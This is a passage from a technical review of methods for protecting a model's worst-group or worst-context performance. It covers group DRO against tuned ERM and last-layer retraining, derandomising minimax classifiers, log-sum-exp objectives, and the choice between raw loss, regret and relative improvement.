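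These findings are a good reason to expect less from group DRO outside a few benchmarks. However, DomainBed tests models on contexts missing from the training data, so a tie there is less relevant to a developer who has training examples from every context.

More recent work supports the point about tuning ERM. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained ERM for longer and varied the training images more. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, and from 41.7% to 75.6% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it fell by about two points. Sagawa and colleagues' tuned ERM had reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, so the ERM baseline on that benchmark has varied by about 14 points depending on how it was trained.

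Balancing the data is almost as simple as ERM. Idrissi and colleagues, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), sampled classes or groups equally often during training. To and colleagues compare their results with those of other methods, again as percentages correct in the worst group:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
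|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, improved recipe | None | 77.9 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| Equal sampling of classes | None | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 77.7 |

In CivilComments, the model must label online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are based on the identities the comments mention. None of the methods tested on it beat ERM by more than 2.6 points, which is close to the reported variation between runs. On CelebA, sampling the classes equally closed almost three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO without using group labels.

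Group DRO keeps a clear lead only on MultiNLI, where it is 8 points above equal sampling of groups. Small differences elsewhere in the table mean little, because most of the figures come from separate papers that used different procedures. The group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI match those from 2019.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, assumes that ERM already learns the right features but gives them too little weight. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes all but the last layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Ideally, this dataset was not used in the initial training.

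A result in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. The researchers trained networks in two ways that differed only in how they divided the training data into artificial environments. Worst-group accuracy was 68.95% for one method and 78.85% for the other. After they refitted the last layer on balanced validation data, the figures were 90.60% and 90.34%. Refitting removed nearly all of the ten-point difference, so a developer who had picked the better network beforehand would have gained nothing.

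Last-layer retraining itself uses a fixed weighting, with equal weight on every group, so it doesn't prove that the objective is unimportant. It changes the data, using examples that the network hasn't already fitted. The losses on these examples are well above zero, so the group weights can affect training.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained small networks with ERM until they relied on a misleading feature, then tried to correct them without fresh data. Most tasks had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each of the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The symmetric version of a task had two groups this small, and the asymmetric version had one. Follicles, a set of about 1,500 microscope images, kept its natural proportions.

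| Task | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
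| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine tasks. It also took far longer, often needing several hundred passes through the data and sometimes over a thousand, while last-layer retraining needed only a few. The datasets were so small that even the longest run took less than two hours, but the same ratio would require a lot of compute for a large model.

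The comparison puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, as Delzer and Bender acknowledge, because they refitted the last layer on images that the network had already trained on, usually eight per group. They did this to give every method the same data. In most tasks the network classified all 32 of these images correctly before refitting, so the loss was close to zero and the layer hardly changed. On Follicles, which had 93 refitting images per group, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and refitting raised worst-group accuracy by almost 23 points. The study is good evidence that group DRO works better than last-layer retraining when no fresh data are available, but it doesn't show that group DRO is better when last-layer retraining has a proper held-out set.

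Group DRO was also at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks already trained with ERM, whose training losses were often very low, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it instead of ERM.

A method that creates new training examples often did better than either. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with group DRO in six tasks, equal in one, and lower in both tissue tasks. This fits Zhai's point that changing the dataset can achieve what changing the weights can't. But the method had help that group DRO didn't, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

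### What regularisation, tuning and group labels each contribute

Regularisation alone doesn't protect the worst context. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it usually harmed the worst group under ERM, because a model that can't fit all the data leaves errors where they add least to the average loss. Regularisation helps when the objective gives small groups enough influence over where those errors fall.

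Choosing ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data gave modest gains over standard training, of 3.7 points on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI. Tuning seems more useful for avoiding bad settings, such as the early stopping that left ERM at 6.7% on Waterbirds.

It also requires enough validation examples from each context. With two images in a group, as in most of Delzer and Bender's tasks, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If ten unrelated models are each right half the time, the chance that at least one labels both images correctly is 94%. In the symmetric smiling task, group DRO reached 4.8% with the true group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic method, even though most of the images the method assigned to one of the rare groups didn't belong there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

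To and colleagues ran their own method with and without group labels on the validation data, which gives a fairly clean measure of what the labels add. The method replaces the last layer with 15 classifiers that rely on different features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.1% either way, and the CheXpert result was slightly worse with the labels. The labels added 5.7 points on CelebA, 4.4 on MultiNLI and 8.1 on MetaShift.

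Labelling every training example seems to add less. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for validation data, yet in the comparison of published results it was within 1.5 points of group DRO on three of the four datasets and 3 points behind on MultiNLI. Labelling a held-out set is a good first step for a developer who can't label the whole training set.

A developer can use the training loss in each context to help judge whether a new objective is worth trying. If the loss is close to zero in every context, reweighting the contexts alone is unlikely to help much, and the developer should first try stronger regularisation or more data from the weak contexts. If the loss is still high in one context, either the model is too limited or the contexts conflict, and a different weighting can change the outcome.

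## Whether one deterministic model can meet the guarantee

Even when contexts conflict and the weights affect the result, training may be unable to produce some models under any weighting, and the minimax solution can be one of them. This matters most to a developer who wants to deploy a single deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

### A model that no weighting selects

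In the three-model table, A has a loss of 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2, B has the reverse, and C has 0.6 in both. If context 1 has weight w and context 2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 − w, B scores w, and C scores 0.6. At least one of A and B always scores 0.5 or less, so no fixed weighting selects C.

If C's losses were 0.4 in both contexts, it would beat A whenever w is below 0.6 and B whenever w is above 0.4, so any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Whether any weight selects C depends on which side of the straight line between A and B it falls. The two losses add up to 1 everywhere on that line, to 1.2 for the original C, which is above it, and to 0.8 for the improved C, which is below it.

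Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with the same numbers and a continuous parameter θ between 0 and 1. The best θ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting leads to one of two other values, where the worst-case loss is 1. Two simple curves produce this pattern:

L_1 = 1.4θ − 0.4θ², L_2 = 1 − 0.6θ − 0.4θ².

Here θ = 0 is A, θ = 1 is B and θ = 0.5 is C. As θ grows, L_1 rises and L_2 falls, so the larger of the two losses is smallest where they cross, at θ = 0.5.

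The two losses have slopes 1 and −1 at C, so with equal weights the gradient of the weighted loss is zero there and C is a stationary point. But the average loss, 0.5 + 0.4θ(1 − θ), is highest at θ = 0.5. Training with equal weights ends at A if it starts from θ = 0.49 and at B if it starts from θ = 0.51.

Minimising the maximum directly avoids this problem. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss, can reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. On these curves, a method that always lowers whichever loss is larger moves towards 0.5 from either side. Group DRO's gradual reweighting does not settle there. Its weights lag behind the losses, so any small departure from 0.5 grows, as one would expect from Słowik and Bottou's analysis.

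### Do neural networks behave like this?

Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and each task has its own loss. Tasks correspond to contexts, except that each task usually has its own output layer, so the task is always specified. Developers can average the task losses with fixed weights or use a special optimiser that adjusts the weights or gradients during training. Researchers have argued for years about whether these optimisers help.

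Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that these methods do not help. They trained networks to translate from English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models with fixed weights, combining nine sampling rates with six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two losses. They chose a small network so that the languages would compete for its capacity.

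On the training data, every special optimiser ended on the curve traced by the fixed weights, and in most runs its weights hardly changed. For French and Romanian, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test loss in both languages, while the special optimisers stayed near equal weights and did worse. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same time to train a network four times as deep improved results in both languages.

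Some earlier reports of gains probably reflect poor tuning of the baseline. On CelebA, with 40 facial attributes as tasks, Xin and colleagues measured average test errors of 9.23% for fixed weights and 9.53% for the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a popular special optimiser. Published errors for MGDA on this benchmark ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a network with two linear layers, one shared by all k tasks and one separate for each task. If the shared layer has at least k units, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once with any positive weights. With fewer units, improving one task can worsen another, and Hu and colleagues prove that fixed weights generally miss some Pareto optimal trade-offs.

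With one shared unit, fixed weights can reach every such trade-off only if we can reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. The signs don't matter because each task's output layer can reverse the shared feature. Three tasks whose best predictions are all negatively correlated with each other fail this condition, because at least one pair stays negatively correlated whichever signs we reverse.

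The theorem is about trade-offs in general, but a small case shows that the minimax solution can be among those missed. In this case, a linear model could fit each of three tasks perfectly on its own, and each pair of targets has a correlation of −0.4. A task's loss is the share of its target left unexplained, so ignoring a task gives a loss of 1.

| Solution with one shared unit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
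|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| Best at weights ½, ½, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The weighted gradients cancel at the minimax solution only if the weights are ½, ½ and 0. With those weights, the network reaches a lower weighted loss by fitting the first two tasks and ignoring the third. So no fixed weighting makes the minimax solution optimal, even in this simple network.

Hu and colleagues saw similar behaviour on real data. They trained a network with one shared unit to predict three torques in a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random weightings of the task losses. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two of the tasks. MGDA and a variant found more balanced solutions, but this isn't a guarantee, because MGDA stops when it can find no step that lowers every loss. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points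 out that such a solution may still be unacceptable on a critical task.

These results conflict much less than they seem to. With two tasks, the condition on signs always holds, because reversing one target makes a negative correlation positive. Xin and colleagues' translation experiments all had two tasks, as did their test on street scenes, so the failure that Hu and colleagues describe had little chance to appear. CelebA has enough tasks, but the reported figure was the average error, which can hide a high error on one task. Hu and colleagues cover only linear networks whose tasks share inputs, and only shared layers with one unit or k − 1 units. They say they don't aim to refute the earlier experiments.

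*AutoScale* (2025) summarises the dispute fairly. In theory, fixed weights can miss trade-offs, but in many large experiments they match or beat special optimisers. Choosing the weights still takes a lot of compute. None of this work tests whether, when many contexts conflict, a large network could perform much better in its worst context than it does with fixed weights.

Theory gives a reason to expect large networks to be better behaved. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the model can be any function, then under mild conditions a problem with limits on its losses has no duality gap, even when the losses are non-convex. This means some weighting of the losses gives the correct optimal value. One condition is that no single input has a positive probability. A function can then copy A on a suitable half of the inputs and B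 on the rest, so its loss in each context is the average of theirs.

A real network can only approximate such a function, and the remaining gap depends on how good the approximation is. A network with one shared unit cannot switch between solutions in this way, but a large network may be able to. Even with no gap, different solutions can still tie at the right weights, so the developer still has to check each context.

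### What a randomised guarantee promises

Randomising between models makes the set of achievable expected losses convex. If a system uses one model with probability t and another otherwise, its expected loss in each context is the corresponding weighted average of theirs, so every point on the line between the two models becomes achievable. Hu and colleagues propose this as a remedy for fixed weights, since every Pareto optimal trade-off then minimises some weighted sum of the losses. But a mixture that minimises a weighted sum only achieves the same value as each model it draws from.

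Unlike C, the coin toss meets a limit of 0.5 in both contexts. But whichever model the coin picks fails completely in one context. If the system tosses the coin for every prediction, about half the predictions in each context are wrong. If the developer tosses it once and deploys the model it picks, every prediction in one context is wrong. Both systems have the same expected losses, so both meet the stated guarantee.

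The gap widens with more contexts. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k contexts and k classifiers, where each classifier is always wrong in a different context and always right in the others. With ten contexts, a uniform mixture of the classifiers has 10% error in each context, but every individual classifier has 100% error in one of them.

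A single draw from the mixture has only a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its loss in a given context exceeds 2k times the expected loss there is at most 1/(2k). Over k contexts, these chances add up to at most one half, so with probability at least one half the draw's loss stays within 2k times the mixture's worst expected loss in every context. For ten contexts and a worst expected error of 10%, the bound is 200%, which is useless because error cannot exceed 100%. At a worst expected error of 1%, the bound is 20%.

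Tossing the coin for every prediction avoids this but is hard to defend to users. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that customers and engineers will ask who is accountable for a random decision and how to explain it. Recording the random numbers makes the decision reproducible, but it doesn't settle who is accountable or how to explain the decision.

### Fixing the coin tosses in advance

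A developer can make the system deterministic by tossing the coin once for each possible input and reusing the result whenever that input recurs. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) generalizes this by dividing the inputs into pieces of small probability and fixing one independent draw for each piece.

This works because of averaging. If a context has 10,000 equally likely inputs and each is assigned to A or B by a fair coin, the resulting model's loss there is almost certainly between 0.48 and 0.52. If the context has only one input, the loss is 0 or 1. More generally, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of k context losses is within ε of its expected value if no input's probability in any context exceeds

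2ε² / ln(2k/δ).

With ten contexts, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, no single input may make up more than about 1 in 1,200 of the inputs in any context. Photographs and long prompts should meet this limit easily because they rarely repeat exactly, but a medical form with a few yes-or-no questions may not.

A hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles an input into a number, can pick the model for each input, so the developer doesn't have to store a list of coin tosses. Larsen and colleagues show that a suitable hash function takes very little extra memory. The system still has to keep every model in the mixture, so "one deterministic model" here means a fixed rule for choosing among those models, not a single ordinary network.

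Independent tosses also treat similar people differently, because two nearly identical loan applications may go to different models. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reduces this problem with locality-sensitive hashing, where the chance that two inputs land in different buckets equals the distance between them. Two applications at a distance of 0.05 share a bucket 95% of the time. But larger buckets mean fewer independent tosses, and so less averaging.

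When inputs repeat often, it can be impossible to make the system deterministic without losing performance. Suppose there are three inputs, and each pair of them has two contexts, one where the correct answer to both is yes and one where it is no. Answering by a fair coin flip gives an error of 0.5 in all six contexts. Any deterministic model must give the same answer to at least two of the inputs, so it is always wrong in one of the contexts for that pair.

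Larsen and colleagues use larger versions of this puzzle to prove that derandomising is computationally hard. A deterministic model matches the coin only if it outputs yes for exactly half the inputs in every list, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard. No fast method always finds a deterministic classifier close to the best one in the class, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, which few researchers expect. The result holds even if the learner knows the distributions exactly and can easily minimise any single weighted loss.

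The hard cases depend on contexts that give the same input different labels. If the probability of each label for a given input is the same in every context, Larsen and colleagues have an efficient method:

1. Train a randomised model with any existing multi-distribution algorithm.
2. Draw roughly 1/ε² further examples from each context.
3. Where an input's examples clearly favour one label, always give that label.
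4. For every other input, fix one draw from the randomised model.

On some inputs, the majority label is the best answer in every context, so no compromise is needed. The other inputs are either too rare or too evenly split for the fixed draws to matter much. The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs, but the running time grows only with the logarithm of their number.

Bird recognition meets this condition, but a chatbot whose users want different answers to the same prompt does not.

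### The price in data

Determinism can also require more data. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* measures the complexity of a class of models by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A randomised model needs about (d + k)/ε² examples to come within ε of the best worst-context loss. But *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* proves that, for some classes and contexts, an algorithm that must return one deterministic model from the class needs at least

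dk / (240,000 ε²)

examples on average to succeed more than three quarters of the time. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.01 and d to be at least 2 ln(8k).

For d = k = 100, the product dk is 50 times the sum d + k. But the constant is so small that the bound is nearly useless for planning. With d = 100, ten contexts and ε = 0.005, it requires only 167 examples. The bound describes how the number of examples needed grows in the worst case, and a particular problem may be much easier.

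The bound covers only deterministic models *from the class*. A rule that uses a hash to switch between several classifiers is deterministic but usually lies outside the class, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Larsen and colleagues' method keeps the (d + k)/ε² rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when labels are consistent. They leave open whether a learner with unlimited computing time can match that rate with a deterministic model from outside the class when contexts disagree about labels.

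Not all related problems have such a gap. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within many overlapping groups, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that deterministic predictors can achieve this with no more samples than randomised ones. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that deterministic predictors need more samples than randomised ones to meet a weaker requirement.

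### Deterministic policies

An agent that acts over many steps faces a similar computational problem. Szepesvári proves that checking whether some deterministic policy meets a set of limits on returns is NP-hard. The proof reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem to this check. That problem is to decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

Each point becomes a state, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting state. With a discount of ½, a deterministic agent that comes back to that state every m steps has a return of 1/(1 − ½^m). In a network of three points, the full tour gives 8/7, a two-step loop gives 4/3, and never coming back gives 1. Two limits, one on the reward and one on its negative, together require a return of exactly 8/7. A deterministic policy meets both only if it completes the tour, so finding one that does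 solves the puzzle.

A randomised policy can average 8/7 without completing any tour, for instance by sometimes taking the two-step loop and sometimes never returning. A linear program is enough to find such a policy. The hardness result applies only to deterministic policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, not to agents with memory.

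## How the scale of the losses changes the answer

In the three-model table, no fixed weighting selects C, which has a loss of 0.6 in both contexts. Squaring the losses before adding them does select C, because it then scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, while A and B each score 1.

This works because squaring changes the scale on which the sum compares losses. If we apply the same increasing function to the loss in every context, the worst context stays the worst, so the minimax solution doesn't change, although minimizing the sum may select a different model. The minimax solution can change if we rescale the contexts differently, for example by subtracting from each loss the lowest loss any model can achieve in that context.

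### One function for every context

Instead of squaring, we can raise each context loss to a power p and add the results. A and B still score 1, and C scores 2 × 0.6^p. C's score is below 1 when p exceeds ln 2 / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 1.36. As p grows, the largest loss dominates the sum.

The log-sum-exp objective does the same with exponentials:

(1/t) ln Σ exp(t L_i).

With k contexts, the sum is at least its largest term and at most k times that term. The objective therefore exceeds the worst-context loss by at most (ln k)/t, and a model that minimises it has a worst-context loss within (ln k)/t of the minimax value. For ten contexts and a tolerance of 0.01, this bound requires a t of about 230. In the three-model table, a t of about 0.82 is enough to select C.

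*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that averages the exponentials instead of adding them, which doesn't change the minimiser. This version approaches the ordinary average as t approaches 0 and the maximum as t goes to infinity. The paper also shows that it equals the value of a game in which an adversary chooses the weights but is penalised by 1/t times their KL divergence from equal weights. A larger t reduces this penalty, so the adversary can move further from equal weights.

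The developer picks this function before training and needs no separate adversary, which seems to support the view that one fixed objective is enough. The objective stays fixed, but the weights in its gradient change with the model, as they do in Skalse and Abate's smooth approximation. Each context's weight is proportional to exp(t L_i). With t = 10, losses of 0.3 and 0.5 give weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If training brings both losses to 0.4, the weights become equal.

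These weights depend only on the current losses, whereas group DRO's weights build up over all past steps. On the two curves from the discussion of non-convexity, group DRO's weights therefore lag and drive the model away from C, which lies at θ = 0.5. But the log-sum-exp objective has a curvature of t − 0.8 at C. The t comes from the opposing slopes of the two losses, and the −0.8 comes from their own curvature. If t is above 0.8, C is a local minimum, and gradient descent with small steps can settle there.

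However, a very large t makes training harder. Li and colleagues show that the objective's maximum curvature eventually grows in proportion to t, which requires a lower learning rate.

### Why minibatches give the wrong gradient

The function has to act on a context's *expected* loss, which training can only estimate from a small batch of examples. Suppose C makes an error on 60% of inputs in each context, and an error counts as 1. Its squared expected loss is then 0.36 per context. But squaring the average loss over n examples gives 0.36 + 0.24/n on average, because random variation raises the average square. With one example per context, C's estimated total is 1.2 on average. A's errors are certain, so its estimate is always 1, and the comparison wrongly favours A. With two examples per context, C's total falls to 0.96 on average, and the comparison correctly favours C.

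Applying the function to each example's loss and then averaging gives a different objective, although ordinary minibatches can estimate it without bias. If every loss is 0 or 1, raising it to a power doesn't change it, so A scores 1 and C scores 1.2 for every p. The exponential version over examples approaches the loss on the worst single example, but a guarantee across contexts needs the loss on the worst context.

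*Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the bias in the gradient of such a composed function falls as an inverse power of the batch size. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) takes a similar approach to worst-case losses over examples. Its minibatch gradients are correct on average for a substitute objective, the expected worst-case loss of a batch, which approaches the true objective as batches grow.

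The squared objective also has an exact fix. The gradient of L² is 2L∇L, so if we estimate L and ∇L from independent batches, twice their product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Exponentials have no equally simple fix, and a large t magnifies any error in the estimates. At t = 230, overestimating a context's loss by 0.01 multiplies its weight relative to the others by ten.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep a running average of each context's loss instead of relying only on the latest batch. Their setting is federated learning, where several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. With a KL penalty on the weights, the number of samples each client needs grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε bounds the size of the remaining gradient. For an earlier method that used large batches, it grows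 as 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the samples needed by 16 instead of 64. The running average includes losses from slightly older models, so the proof has to control how fast the model changes.

With many contexts, evaluating all of them at each step takes a lot of compute. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly and adds one extra variable to optimise. The new objective is a sum with one term per context, so a random sample of contexts gives an unbiased gradient, and its minimum over the extra variable is within a chosen ρ of log-sum-exp. This removes the bias from sampling contexts but not the bias from estimating the loss within each one, because the new function is still nonlinear in that loss.

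### Three scales, two answers

Rescaling each context separately raises a different problem, which exact gradients wouldn't solve. Suppose model X has losses of 0.32 and 0.20 in two contexts, and model Y has losses of 0.40 and 0.08. A model that serves only the first context can reach a loss of 0.30 at best, and one that serves only the second can reach 0.05. A simple baseline, such as predicting the same average value for everyone, has a loss of 0.5 in both contexts.

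We can compare the models by raw loss, by regret (the loss minus the best attainable loss) or by relative improvement, which is the fraction of the possible gain over the baseline that a model achieves:

(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − best attainable loss).

| Measure | X, context 1 | X, context 2 | Y, context 1 | Y, context 2 | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | X |
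| Regret | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Y |
| Relative improvement | 90% | 67% | 50% | 93% | X |

X has the lower worst-case loss. Its regret is concentrated in context 2, where its loss of 0.20 is low in absolute terms but four times the lowest attainable loss. X is again better on relative improvement, because the loss in context 1 can be reduced by only 0.20 and Y achieves only half of that reduction.

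### Raw loss or regret

The argument for using raw loss rather than regret is that a model's errors affect users regardless of how well another model could have done. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is not helped by the fact that no available model would have done much better. If the loss measures harm in the same unit in every context, and the developer wants to limit the greatest expected harm, raw loss is the right scale.

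Minimising the worst-context loss works badly when some of the loss is unavoidable and that part differs between contexts. Słowik and Bottou consider a context whose images come from bad cameras. Its loss will be higher than the others' under any model, so minimising the worst-context loss amounts to training for that context alone. This can improve performance slightly there and reduce it greatly everywhere else. They regard better data collection as the ideal solution.

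Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small numerical case. The task is to guess a number, with squared error as the loss. In context 1 the number is always 0.1, and in context 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only allowed guesses are 0.3 and 0.6:

| Guess | Loss in context 1 | Loss in context 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
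|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Using raw loss gives a guess of 0.6, which lowers the loss in context 2 by 0.03 but raises it in context 1 by 0.21. Noise accounts for 0.25 of the loss in context 2, and no guess could remove it. Using minimax regret gives a guess of 0.3.

Regret also gives a more informative guarantee when one model is nearly the best in every context. Agarwal and Zhang show that, given enough data, minimising the worst regret then finds a model whose loss in each context is close to the best for that context. The guarantee for raw loss only keeps the loss in every context below roughly that of the noisiest one. This advantage disappears if the unavoidable loss is the same everywhere, and the two criteria select the same model if the best attainable losses are equal.

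Agarwal and Zhang also give an example against their own criterion. One model has losses of 0.5 in context 1 and 0.9 in context 2, and another has 0.5 + ε and 0.4, for a tiny ε. The best attainable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the models' worst regrets are 0.5 and 0.5 + ε. Minimizing the worst regret therefore selects the first model, even though the second is far better in context 2 and almost as good in context 1. But this is as much a weakness of taking a maximum as of using regret. Group DRO, which uses raw losses, would likewise select a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.5 over one with 0.5 + ε and 0.

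A more serious objection is that a model can have low regret and still perform poorly, if the best available model is also poor. When a hospital's records are bad because nobody paid for better ones, the best attainable loss there is high, so a model's regret may be low. The best attainable loss also depends on which models the developer allows, so adding a better specialist model for one context raises every other model's regret there, even though their predictions stay the same.

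### Relative improvement as a bargain

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that regret still compares absolute amounts. If a group can gain only 0.02 over the baseline, a regret of 0.03 looks small but leaves the group worse off than the baseline would. They propose maximising the smallest relative improvement instead.

They treat the choice of model as a bargain between groups. If the groups fail to agree, they all get the baseline, and the most each could hope for is the model that is best for it alone. Maximising the smallest relative improvement is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two groups whose achievable losses meet certain convexity conditions, it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

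- **Pareto optimality**: no other model is at least as good for both groups and better for one.
- **Symmetry**: swapping the groups' labels only swaps their outcomes.
- **Scale invariance**: multiplying a group's losses by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which model wins.
- **Individual monotonicity**: allowing more models can't harm a group, provided that the other group's best attainable loss and the baseline stay the same.

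Regret violates scale invariance. If we double every loss in context 1, X's regrets become 0.04 and 0.15, and Y's become 0.20 and 0.03, so X now has the smaller maximum regret. The relative improvements don't change. This is a defect if the unit of loss is arbitrary, as when temperature errors are measured in Celsius in one context and Fahrenheit in another. But if the losses are deaths per thousand patients, doubling them in one hospital should affect the decision.

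John Nash's older bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over the baseline, is also scale-invariant. Han and colleagues reject it for fair learning because, under it, allowing more models can harm a group. No solution satisfies all four axioms for more than two groups, so Han and colleagues keep the first three and weaken monotonicity. They break ties by raising the second-smallest relative improvement, then the third, and so on.

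Relative improvement also has a guarantee that regret lacks. If the baseline is one of the allowed models, no group ends up worse off than with the baseline. The baseline's relative improvement is zero in every group, so the model with the highest minimum improvement can't be below zero in any group.

Han and colleagues tested the criteria on 2018 American census data, using linear models to predict the logarithm of income. In North Dakota, with age as the only input, the possible gain over the baseline was about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the worst regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave 57% for both.

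The −74% is a percentage of a very small possible gain. On a scale where non-white workers could gain 1, white workers could gain about 0.1, and the regret solution leaves both groups with a regret of roughly 0.18. Equalising relative improvement lowers the white workers' regret to about 0.04 and raises the non-white workers' to 0.43. In absolute terms, non-white workers lose almost twice as much as white workers gain. The experiment shows clearly that the two criteria disagree, but it can't show which is fairer, because it scores both on the scale that one of them optimises.

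Such disagreements are probably common. Across 400 cases (50 states, two ways of dividing workers and four single inputs), the ratio of the two groups' possible gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of cases, and one group's possible gain was more than twice the other's in 26%.

Fixed weights were enough to find all of these solutions. Han and colleagues fitted models at 10,001 weightings of the two groups, which traced the full curve of efficient trade-offs in this convex problem. Each criterion's solution was a point on that curve, and the right weighting depended on the scale of the losses.

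### When the best attainable loss is only an estimate

Both regret and relative improvement require the best achievable loss in each context, which nobody knows exactly. The obvious way to estimate it is to train a separate model for each context, but this is hardest in contexts with little data. There, the model's training loss tends to be too low because it has fitted noise, and its held-out loss tends to be too high because it learned from too few examples. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding data from the other contexts at a reduced weight, tuning that weight on validation data from the context of interest, and using the resulting performance as the estimate.

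If our estimate of the best attainable loss in a context is too high, a model may achieve a lower loss, and we can then correct the estimate. For example, Y's loss of 0.08 in context 2 would show that an estimate of 0.11 is too high. We can't catch an estimate that is too low this way. If we put the best attainable loss in context 1 at 0.24 instead of 0.30, the worst regret becomes 0.15 for X and 0.16 for Y, and the choice switches from Y to X. No model will reach 0.24, but that won't show that the estimate is wrong, because training may simply have failed to find the best model.

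Subtracting an estimate can still reduce random error. When two models are evaluated on the same noisy examples, much of the noise affects both losses and cancels in the difference. For squared loss and a convex set of prediction functions, Agarwal and Zhang prove that this cancellation keeps worst-case regret within a constant multiple of its smallest possible value, plus an error that falls as 1/n with n examples. They also construct a case where the error in worst-case raw loss falls no faster than about 1/√n.

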